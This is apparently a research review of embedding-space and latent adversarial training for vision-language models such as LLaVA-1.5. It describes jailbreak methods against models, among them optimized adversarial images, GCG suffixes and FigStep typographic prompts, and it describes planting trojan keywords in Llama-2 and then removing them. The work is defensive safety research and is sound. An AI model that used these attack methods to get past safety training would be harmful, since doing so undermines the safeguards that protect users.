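# Embedding-space and latent adversarial training for vision-language models

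## How images reach the language model and where training can attack

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can upload a photograph or screenshot, ask a question about it and get a text answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. An image can be part of a jailbreak, and a change to its pixels that a person would hardly notice may be enough to make a model comply.

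Adversarial training is the standard defense against such inputs. At each training step, developers attack the model and teach it to behave well under the attack. For images, this has usually meant altering pixels. Embedding-space adversarial training instead alters the vectors into which the model converts an image, and latent adversarial training alters the vectors it computes from those. Proponents expect a model that stays safe under these changes to resist a wider range of attacks, including ones not used in training. The main questions about these methods are whether that is true, how much computing they require, and how much they reduce the model's usefulness.

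### The path of an image through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which combines an image encoder (CLIP), a projector and a language model (Vicuna). This small open model is far behind current systems, but its parts are simple and jailbreak researchers have used the LLaVA family heavily.

Software first makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 576 patches. In the 13-billion-parameter version, these vectors have 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), whereas the language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) with 5,120 numbers. The projector, a two-layer network, converts each patch's vector to the longer length. The first LLaVA did this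 by multiplying by a single matrix, W, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. The model joins the converted vectors, called image embeddings, to the embeddings of the user's text in a single sequence, and the same layers then process both.

Newer models use the same principle with different numbers of embeddings. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 pixels and merges each block of four vectors into one, which leaves 256 embeddings per view. LLaVA-NeXT can use many more, with an image filling up to 2,880 positions in the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

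Every layer of the language model updates a vector, called the hidden activation, at each position. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so image and text can mix only through attention. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traced this mixing by cutting the attention links from image positions to question positions, a few layers at a time, and recording how far the probability of the right answer fell. General features of the whole image pass into the question positions in the lower layers, and details of the objects relevant to the question follow in the middle layers. The higher layers carry the combined result to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

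Other methods give similar results. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) estimated how much of the information that predicts the answer is found only in the image positions. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, this share peaks early and falls to roughly 6% by the end, when 82% is found only in the language positions. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) assigns layers 1 to 4 to reading the image and layers 5 to 13 to combining it with the text, but finds a different division in Qwen2-VL. The choice of which layer to attack should therefore matter, and the best layer for one model may not be the best for another. However, all three studies used harmless questions about pictures, so they show where visual information travels but not where the model decides to refuse.

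### Three places to disturb the model

The encoder *V* and projector *P* turn an image *x* into the embeddings *P*(*V*(*x*)). A pixel attack replaces *x* with *x* + δ, where the attacker optimizes δ. An embedding attack replaces *P*(*V*(*x*)) with *P*(*V*(*x*)) + δ, and can also perturb or add vectors at the text positions. A latent attack adds δ to the hidden activations at one or more layers.

An attacker who can change the embeddings directly has more freedom than one who can change only the image. A 336 by 336 color image consists of 338,688 numbers, while its embeddings in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 consist of 2,949,120, almost nine times as many. Real images can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible embeddings, and most altered embeddings don't correspond to any image. An attacker can't upload such embeddings to an ordinary chatbot and needs a copy of the model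 to use them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call the embedding attack unrealistically strong for language models and use it to approximate the worst case.

The artificial attack, which optimizes embeddings directly, is more practical for training. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) considered optimizing an adversarial image and adversarial text together. This would have required running the image through a computationally heavy encoder at every step and searching the vocabulary for the text, so they optimized embeddings for both instead. How a limit on pixel changes translates into a limit on embedding changes is a theoretical question.

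### Why a picture is easier to optimize than a sentence

An attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each number in the input to make a chosen response more likely. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so the attacker can change them slightly in that direction and compute the gradient again. Text tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to replace one token with another, with no valid input in between.

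Attacks through images worked far better than attacks through text in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran the two leading text attacks of the time on Vicuna and got toxic output in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on the older model GPT-2 in which brute force had already found a working input. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. With images, they started from random noise, took at most 500 gradient steps, and made LLaVA and three other vision-language models produce the chosen toxic text every time.

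Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared attacks through images and text. They optimized an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then optimized 32 tokens of text, the number of positions the image occupies, toward the same goal. The text attack used about 12 times as much computation and was less effective, even when no pixel in the image could change by more than 16/255 of its range. The image's effect also extended far beyond the 66 sentences. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 50% of requests about violence and crime when shown an ordinary picture of a panda, and to 80% when the picture was altered within that limit. The high starting rate shows that the attack had little safety training to overcome. In a separate test, a LLaVA built on the more carefully trained LLaMA-2-Chat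 produced toxic text in 9% of outputs without the attack and 52% with it.

Qi and colleagues warned that better methods for searching over text might narrow the gap, and to some extent they have. A year later, Zou and colleagues found that GCG, a text attack that appends an optimized string to the request, succeeded on 89% of requests to the language model Mistral-7B, close to the 92% for an embedding attack. On the better-defended Llama-3-8B, the rates were 45% and 80%. Image attacks have advanced too. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) report a single image that works across many requests, with success rates of up to 93% on some models.

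### Adversarial training as a contest

The usual formula comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, *x* an input, *y* the correct output, and *L* the loss, which is high when the model does badly. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and its size is the perturbation budget. A common choice lets every pixel change by at most ε. The attacker's inner problem is to find the change in *S* that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

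Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget. With a limit of ε per pixel, this means clipping any pixel that has gone too far.
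5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final point.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where Π is the projection. The developer then updates the weights on the disturbed input, as in ordinary training, and moves to the next batch. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A low loss under the worst permitted change would amount to a guarantee, but one that covers only changes inside *S*, and only if the attack really found the worst of them.

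A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the loss has to be defined on text. In the attack step, Yin and colleagues adjust the embeddings to make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here are steps" likely and a refusal unlikely. In the training step, they adjust the weights to make the refusal likely again. To attack at a different place, a developer moves the perturbation δ there and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

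In 2023 Qi and colleagues thought adversarial training was unpromising for vision-language models. It would take too much compute at this scale, and most versions assumed a fixed set of classes. A jailbreak image also does not have to look harmless, so there is little reason to train only against small perturbations. Attacking embeddings reduces the compute needed, and a loss on text removes the need for fixed classes. The problem of perturbation size remains, because an attacker who does not care how the image looks can exceed any limit the developer chose.

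Representation rerouting, the method of Zou and colleagues, drops the inner problem, so it runs no attack during training. The developer feeds the model examples of harmful content and pushes the hidden activations away from their original direction, while holding the activations on harmless text in place. Zou and colleagues argue that adversarial training tends to fail against attacks that it did not include, whereas the internal states behind a harmful answer are the same whichever attack produced them. If so, a developer needs examples that cover the harmful outputs, but not all the inputs that might lead to them. However, the method has no set *S* to define what the model should withstand. Embedding and latent attacks are used only after training, to test the model.

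### Images that hide nothing

Some image jailbreaks involve no optimization. *FigStep* (2023) describes the best-known example, in which the attacker types the forbidden request into a picture and asks the model to answer it in steps. The model reads the words correctly and complies. *FigStep* attributes this to the embedding space, where images have acquired the meanings of words but the safety training attached to those words has not carried over.

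Protection against one kind of attack can fail to protect against the other. Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA after VLGuard, a form of safety training that pairs harmful images and questions with safe answers. The model resisted FigStep but not an optimized image or GCG. There is reason to expect the opposite failure too, because the pixels in a page of legible text differ too much from those in a harmless photograph to fall within a small budget around it. A model could therefore pass every test with altered pixels and still follow written instructions in a picture.

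*StructBreak* (2026) reports that attacks using written text have become much less effective against frontier models such as GPT-5, and that optimized perturbations often fail on models other than the one they targeted and may not survive image compression. Its own attack places harmful requests within complicated diagrams, where they are also visible.

### Scoring an attack

Researchers measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model complies with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule as a judge, a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The judge is rarely a person, because a single study can produce thousands of responses.

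The crudest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the response for specific strings. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever the chosen toxic word appeared, and found a few cases in which Vicuna used the word and then immediately said it was joking. Another early rule counted every response that did not open with a stock refusal as a success. That rule would understate how well rerouting works, because a rerouted model may produce incoherent text, which is useless to an attacker but would still count as a success.

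Trained classifiers read the whole response, but they also disagree. Qi and colleagues scored the same MiniGPT-4 outputs with two toxicity classifiers and got 53.6% from one and 46.4% from the other. Language models prompted to act as judges can differ much more. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four automated judges on 596 human-labeled responses. Precision is the share of responses the judge called harmful that people had also labeled harmful. Recall is the share of responses people had labeled harmful that the judge caught. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

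| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three language models in the table are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so they are poor examples of their kind. Adding one sentence of refusal before harmful text also reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts.

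Better judges narrow the spread but don't eliminate it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges, running the five that rely on a language model with the same, larger model. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with human labelers on 92% of one dataset, and the HarmBench classifier agreed on 88%. On a harder dataset without plain refusals, human labelers rated as failures about a third of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge reported. JADES had some advantage on the first dataset because its developers also built that dataset.

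The attack success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some studies give an attack one try per request, while others sample many responses and score the most successful one. A fall from 60% to 5% within one study, under one judge and one counting rule, is evidence that a defense had an effect, but rates of 5% and 8% from studies that scored differently do not establish which defense is stronger.

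## What theory says about robustness in embedding space

Developers who train on perturbed embeddings expect protection against pixel attacks, even though training changes no pixels. The theoretical argument is that if the embeddings of all altered images fall within a known region around the clean embeddings, a model that is safe throughout that region is safe against all of those images.

### The containment argument

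Treat the encoder and projector as a single function *g* that turns an image *x* into its embeddings. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a function Lipschitz if there is a number *L* such that

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

for every pair of inputs. *L* is then a limit on how much *g* can stretch the distance between two images. Distance here is Euclidean: square all the differences, add them up and take the root. To protect one image, the inequality only has to hold close to that image, and the local *L* is often much smaller than the global one. The argument then runs as follows:

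1. An attacker changes the image by at most a distance *e*.
2. The inequality puts the new embeddings within *L* × *e* of the clean ones.
3. Suppose the language model refuses a certain harmful request for every set of embeddings in that ball.
4. It then refuses the request for every image the attacker can make within the budget.

It doesn't matter how the attacker found the change, so even a stronger pixel attack developed later won't help if it stays within the same budget.

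LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes an input of 338,688 pixel values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes each value by 8/255, a common limit, moves the input a distance of 8/255 × √338,688, or about 18.3. If *L* were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the model would have to be safe within a radius of about 36.5. That radius would also cover some attacks of a different kind, such as turning 111 pixels from black to white, which moves the input about the same distance.

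In the 7-billion-parameter version, the embeddings consist of 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, for a total of 2,359,296 coordinates, seven times the number of pixel values. Images can therefore fill only a thin surface that takes up almost none of the ball's volume. A model that is safe throughout the ball is also safe against the pixel attacks, but resisting those attacks requires far less.

The shape of the budget can widen this gap. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) sets out the standard formula for text models, which limits each vector separately. A total distance of 36.5 spread evenly over 576 vectors is only 1.5 per vector. But a pixel attack might concentrate its effect on one patch, so the limit for every vector must be 36.5 to be sure of containing the ball. An attack that moved every vector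 that far would move the embeddings by a total of 876.

The same radius can also be a much larger relative change in one model than in another. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that image embeddings are longer than text embeddings in every model it examined, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and that some have lengths above 100,000. A perturbation of length 36.5 would change a vector that long by less than 0.04%. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) also found a large mismatch between image and text in all the models it analyzed. A developer who copies a budget from a text model, or from a vision-language model with a different projector, may therefore be training against an attack far weaker or stronger than intended.

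### How far the encoder can stretch a change

Everything so far depends on *L*. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a chain of layers stretches them by at most the product of the layers' limits. This product is easy to compute, but Brau and colleagues warn that it is usually far too large. The directions one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

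Multiplying the layers' constants may not give a finite bound for a model that uses attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite *L* if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, and both the vectors and the weights depend on the inputs. When the vectors are very large, a small change in the weights moves the average a long way. LipsFormer, one of the designs that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) surveys, avoids the problem by replacing attention, layer normalization and other parts with Lipschitz versions. Developers who build on an existing encoder such as CLIP can't make these replacements.

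Pixel values have a fixed range, however, so a finite *L* does exist for real images. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that on any bounded set of inputs, the *L* of an attention layer is at most a constant times √*n*, where *n* is the number of vectors. For 576 patches √*n* is 24, before the constant and for only one layer. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a limit on the local stretch of one attention head that takes account of where the head is attending:

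$$\|J\| \le \|W^V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\right)$$

*J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and its norm is the local stretch. *X* holds the input vectors, *W<sup>V</sup>* and *A* come from the head's weights, and each row *P<sub>i</sub>* of *P* holds the attention weights from position *i* to the others. The last factor measures how easily those weights change. It never exceeds 1/2, and it approaches zero when a position attends to only one other or spreads its attention evenly over very many. On ImageNet photographs, this limit was tighter than earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-L, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses. It covers only one attention block at a time, so a limit for the whole encoder has to combine the limits for all the blocks.

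An experiment with language models shows how large such combined limits can become. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes models trained with *L* held down throughout. One with 145 million parameters and an *L* below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the provable limit to 10<sup>264</sup>. The true stretch was surely much smaller, but a ball based on that limit would contain every embedding the model could receive.

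A developer could instead measure the stretch on sample images, but the largest stretch found this way is only a lower limit on *L*, so a ball based on it may be too small to contain the worst attack. Random noise is an especially poor test because, as *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) points out, it spreads over all pixel directions, with only a tiny part along the direction that an attack exploits. Optimized attacks suggest that the worst-case stretch is large in practice. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues changed pixels by at most 2/255, and the average score of LLaVA-1.5 7B on captioning and question answering fell from 76.2 to 2.25.

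Schlarmann and colleagues responded by reducing the stretch. They trained the encoder on altered images to minimize

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ<sub>Org</sub> is the original encoder, φ is the new one and *z* is the altered image. This keeps the new embeddings of an attacked image close to the old embeddings of the clean one, so the language model needs no retraining. With the new encoder, LLaVA scored 33.2 under the same attack and 71.1 without one. *E$^2$AT* (2025) applies a similar loss to the projector. If *L* falls, a smaller ball around each image is enough, so training the encoder and training the language model on disturbed embeddings can complement each other. But the loss that Schlarmann and colleagues used covers only a summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA reads the patch vectors from an earlier layer.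 The protection of those vectors is an observed side effect that the loss does not enforce.

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) uses the Lipschitz inequality to argue that images are more vulnerable than text. Its proof takes a radius within which the model is safe in embedding space and converts it into a smaller radius in pixel space, because the encoder can amplify changes. This shows that the guaranteed radius is smaller for pixels, but not that the actual safe radius is. The Lipschitz constant *L* is only an upper bound on how much the encoder amplifies a change, and a given change to the pixels may hardly move the embeddings at all.

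### What training on found attacks can guarantee

Even if *L* is known exactly, the model has to be safe at every point of the ball. Adversarial training can't establish this because its attack may miss the worst point, so training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note. Each point has more than two million coordinates, so no developer can check the rest of the ball by sampling.

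Brau and colleagues separate robustness from certification, the ability to prove robustness by a computation on the finished model. A model can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding the exact worst case for attention is NP-hard when each input number can vary within its own interval, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Existing verification programs instead compute bounds on the worst case, with no guarantee of how loose those bounds are. A poor result may therefore come from a fragile model or from a loose bound.

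Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the model. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. If the top answer has probability *p<sub>A</sub>* under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability *p<sub>B</sub>*, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the vote, where Ψ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the model refuses in 99% of noisy copies and complies in 1%. Then *R* is about 2.3σ. To certify the distance of 18.3 from the LLaVA example, σ would have to be almost 8, when the whole range from black to white is 1. No picture would survive that. Smoothing can certify much smaller changes, and Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended it to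 models that answer in free text, provided that an outside classifier compares the answers with a limited error rate. They also showed that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than usual are enough, with little loss. Certifying the whole path from image to generated answer remains difficult, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), and most existing certificates cover individual parts such as the encoder.

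Certified radii for simpler image classifiers are also small. In Brau and colleagues' example from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures, an ordinary network changed its answer after the picture moved a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have an *L* of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. By comparison, changing every value in such a picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design in this example.

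Fu and Wang proved a theorem about embedding-space adversarial training in a linear transformer, a much simpler model that has attention but no softmax. The model solves regression problems, and its prompt consists of solved examples followed by a question. A matrix converts each example into an embedding, and the training attack moves each embedding by up to a radius ε. At test time, a different attack alters the last few examples before the conversion, as a stand-in for a jailbreak string at the end of a prompt. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error under the test attack, and this limit falls as ε grows, so training on disturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on the original input.

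The upper limit on the error also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small. The containment argument explains only why they should not be too large. The largest singular value is the *L* of the conversion, and if it is large, a small change to the input can move the embedding outside a ball of fixed radius. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, a larger ε need not reduce the error itself. The theorem also doesn't cover images, where a deep nonlinear encoder replaces the matrix.

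### Pictures outside the ball

Containment covers only small changes, so it does not apply to FigStep and other attacks that write instructions in a picture. If black letters cover 5% of a white page, for example, the distance from the blank page is about 130, seven times the 18.3 in the earlier example.

This doesn't prove that such pictures are outside the ball in embedding space, because the encoder may compress a large change in pixels into a small change in embeddings. But a useful encoder has to keep the embeddings of pictures with different content apart, and the model can only follow written instructions if the embeddings encode the words.

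Enlarging the ball to include such pictures could also make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a user asks "How do I make this?" and attaches a photograph. The model should answer if the photograph shows a cake and refuse if it shows a bomb. If the ball around the bomb's embeddings is large enough to contain the cake's, training the model to refuse throughout the ball teaches it to refuse the cake as well. A budget that is too large therefore predictably causes over-refusal, which developers have to measure.

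### The case for attacking hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea later in the network, with the ball centered on the hidden activations at a chosen layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make the main case for it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They are concerned about failures that developers haven't thought of and so have no examples of. They don't expect real attackers to have access to the activations.

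Trojans show most clearly how a latent attack could find failures that a search over inputs misses. Someone poisons the training data so that a secret keyword makes the model misbehave. A developer who doesn't know the keyword has little chance of finding it by searching over text, so ordinary adversarial training will probably miss the failure. But the keyword must produce some internal state that later layers turn into bad behavior, and a latent attack can search for that state directly. Casper and colleagues expect this to be easier than searching over inputs, because a model's inner layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form.

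Vision-language models give a further reason to expect broad robustness from latent training. After image and text have mixed, a single disturbance can stand in for an attack through either channel. If a jailbreak image and a jailbreak prompt lead to similar states at the attacked layer, training on those states should defend against both. Whether the states are similar has to be tested experimentally. The geometry is also more complicated for text than for images, because an attack that appends a string to the prompt adds new positions instead of only shifting the clean activations.

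For containment to hold at a hidden layer, *L* has to cover the encoder, the projector and all the language-model layers before the attacked layer. Those layers include attention, which makes the limit even harder to establish. If the developer finds no state in the ball that causes a failure, the model may be safe, or the dangerous state may be outside the ball.

### States that no input produces

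Because a latent attack changes hidden states directly, it can find unknown failures, but it can also find failures that can never happen. Casper and colleagues note that some hidden states have no input that leads to them, because the functions from one layer to the next don't usually reach every possible output.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that this explanation is wrong for most modern language models, which normalize vectors at the start of each block and then add the result of the block to its input. Such a block computes *x* + *b*(*N*(*x*)), where *N* is the normalization and *b* is any continuous function. The proof that it can reach any target *y* is short:

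1. Normalization keeps *N*(*x*) within a fixed distance of zero, so *b*(*N*(*x*)) can't be longer than some number *M*.
2. Define *F*(*x*) = *y* − *b*(*N*(*x*)). Its output is never longer than *M* + ‖*y*‖, so *F* maps a ball of slightly larger radius into itself.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves some point *x*\* where it is.
4. Then *x*\* = *y* − *b*(*N*(*x*\*)), which means that *x*\* + *b*(*N*(*x*\*)) = *y*.

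The same holds for a stack of blocks, so every hidden state has some set of embeddings that produces it. An attacker who could choose any embeddings could therefore reach every hidden state without perturbing a hidden layer directly. The advantage of a latent attack is that a small change to a hidden layer can reach states that might require a huge change to the embeddings.

Casper and colleagues are nonetheless right that most hidden states do not arise from real inputs, because images and text produce only a minority of possible embeddings. Training methods that optimize embeddings directly, such as that of Yin and colleagues, need not stay near that minority.

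Jiang and Haghtalab's result also rules out safety over the whole embedding space, at least for what the final layer outputs in a single pass. They found embeddings that made GPT-2's final layer produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. Such embeddings must also exist for any harmful sentence, whatever safety training the model has received. A defense in embedding space is therefore impossible without a perturbation budget. The theorem does not extend to normal use, where the model receives tokens and generates its answer one token at a time.

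For text, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) made the objection precise in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden activations to change its behavior, and proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. This holds for random vectors and for vectors computed in the usual way, from the difference between two sets of prompts. Even a vector designed to match a real prompt at one position fails to match it at the next. They conclude that successfully steering a model into harmful behavior is not evidence that a prompt could do the same.

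The theorem is weaker than it sounds. An exact match is very unlikely anyway, because there are finitely many prompts of a given length and infinitely many possible activations, and an attacker needs only a state close enough to cause the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues looked for near matches in three models by trying to recover a prompt from the steered activations and by adding many examples to the prompt. The activations stayed far from the target, but a better prompt could still exist. Images also give an attacker finer control than text, so results about prompts may overstate how many states an attacker can't reach in a vision-language model.

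Training on unreachable states can still be useful. The later layers may respond to a reachable state and its unreachable neighbors in much the same way, in which case correcting failures at the neighbors also corrects them at the reachable state. The training does harm when the attack finds failures unrelated to any real input and correcting them costs the model useful behavior.

### Choosing the layer and the budget

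The choice of layer affects both sides of this argument. An attack on the embeddings stays close to what an image can do, but its effect must pass through the whole language model to produce an abstract state such as "this request is harmless". A small change deeper in the model may be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single direction in the activations switched refusal on or off. A late attack can therefore expose a weakness that an early one misses, but it leaves fewer layers to correct the error, and the layers before it process only unperturbed inputs. Casper and colleagues got their best results in transformers from relatively early layers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

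Some methods attack several depths at once. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes latent training at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, with a budget of 6.0 and 16 steps of gradient descent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) places the attack at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth, with a budget of 2.0 and 8 steps. The budgets and step counts don't show which attack is stronger, because activation scales differ between models and an attack with few steps may stop well inside its budget.

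A small budget keeps the perturbed states close to real ones, but it may exclude the states that real attacks produce. A large budget includes more of those states, but also many more that no input can produce. Casper and colleagues tried to limit these unreachable states by clipping each activation to the range seen in the current batch of clean examples. Clipping removes extreme values, but it still allows combinations of ordinary values that never occur together. It may also exclude a real attack that works by pushing an activation outside its normal range.

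They also tried measuring distance relative to each activation's normal variation and found no clear improvement. In their experience, latent training is sensitive to the choice of layer, and they know of no principled way to set the budget. They trained with many settings and compared how the resulting models performed. This kind of search can only favor settings that work against the tested attacks, but the method is meant to defend against attacks that nobody has thought to test.

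## Experiments on text-only language models

Researchers first applied embedding-space and latent adversarial training to text-only language models, and later methods for vision-language models reuse much of the procedure. The experiments test whether a model that withstands perturbations to its embeddings or latent activations, which chatbot users cannot make, also withstands prompts written by users. The models tested were open, had at most 32 billion parameters, and were far weaker than current systems.

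### Training without examples of the failure

Casper and colleagues use untargeted latent attacks, which make a good answer less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. The loss is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, except that the perturbation is applied to a hidden layer, so the developer needs no examples of bad behavior.

Casper and colleagues planted failures in Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to remove them without training on examples of them again. They first trained the model on 10,000 desirable answers, 10,000 undesirable answers and eight trojans, each pairing a keyword such as "alpha" with a fixed nonsense sentence. They then trained it on only desirable answers while applying a latent attack at layer 4, an embedding attack, or random noise with the same norm as the latent attack. A method succeeded if the model still predicted desirable text well but now predicted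 the undesirable text and the trojan sentences poorly.

The better method depended on the dataset. On BeaverTails, a collection of answers with harmful and harmless labels, latent attacks were better at making the model forget harmful text, but embedding attacks were better at removing the trojans. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, latent attacks were better at removing the same eight trojans. Some runs left the trojans more firmly in place than before, whether they used latent attacks, embedding attacks or random noise. Trojans were the clearest theoretical case for latent attacks, so these results support latent attacks only weakly.

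The strongest results came from an image classifier. Casper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, attacking either the pixels or the activations near the end of the network, and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that the training had not included. They plotted the best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness and measured the area under the curve. Training on latent attacks improved this area by 68% more than training on pixel attacks did. Most versions of the classifier trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the unfamiliar attacks. In a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, training on latent attacks did only about 1% better than training on embedding attacks.

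### Steering toward a harmful answer

Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and an untargeted attack is a poor imitation of one. It can succeed by making the model write nonsense, whereas a jailbreaker wants a usable answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the attack a target. Their data consist of harmful requests *x*, each with a refusal *c* and a harmful answer *r*. The attack adds δ to the hidden activations and minimizes

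$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The first term is small when the harmful answer is likely, and the second is small when the refusal is unlikely. The defense loss swaps the two answers:

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The developer trains the weights on *L*<sub>defense</sub> + *L*<sub>benign</sub>, where the second loss preserves ordinary behavior on harmless requests. It can reward good answers to those requests, or it can penalize any change in the model's output probabilities from those of the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from the penalty. One update runs as follows:

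1. Take a batch of harmful requests with their refusals and harmful answers.
2. Add a perturbation to the hidden activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only at the positions of the request. The positions of the answer stay untouched, because the attack and the defense score different answers.
3. Holding the weights fixed, run projected gradient descent on all four perturbations together to lower *L*<sub>attack</sub>. Each layer has its own limit on Euclidean length.
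4. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute *L*<sub>defense</sub>.
5. Compute *L*<sub>benign</sub> on harmless requests with no perturbation, add it, and update the weights.

Because the attack takes the most computation, a developer may reuse it for several weight updates. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* takes four gradient steps on the weights in each round of training and stops after 500 steps. It trains only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) and leaves the original weights unchanged.

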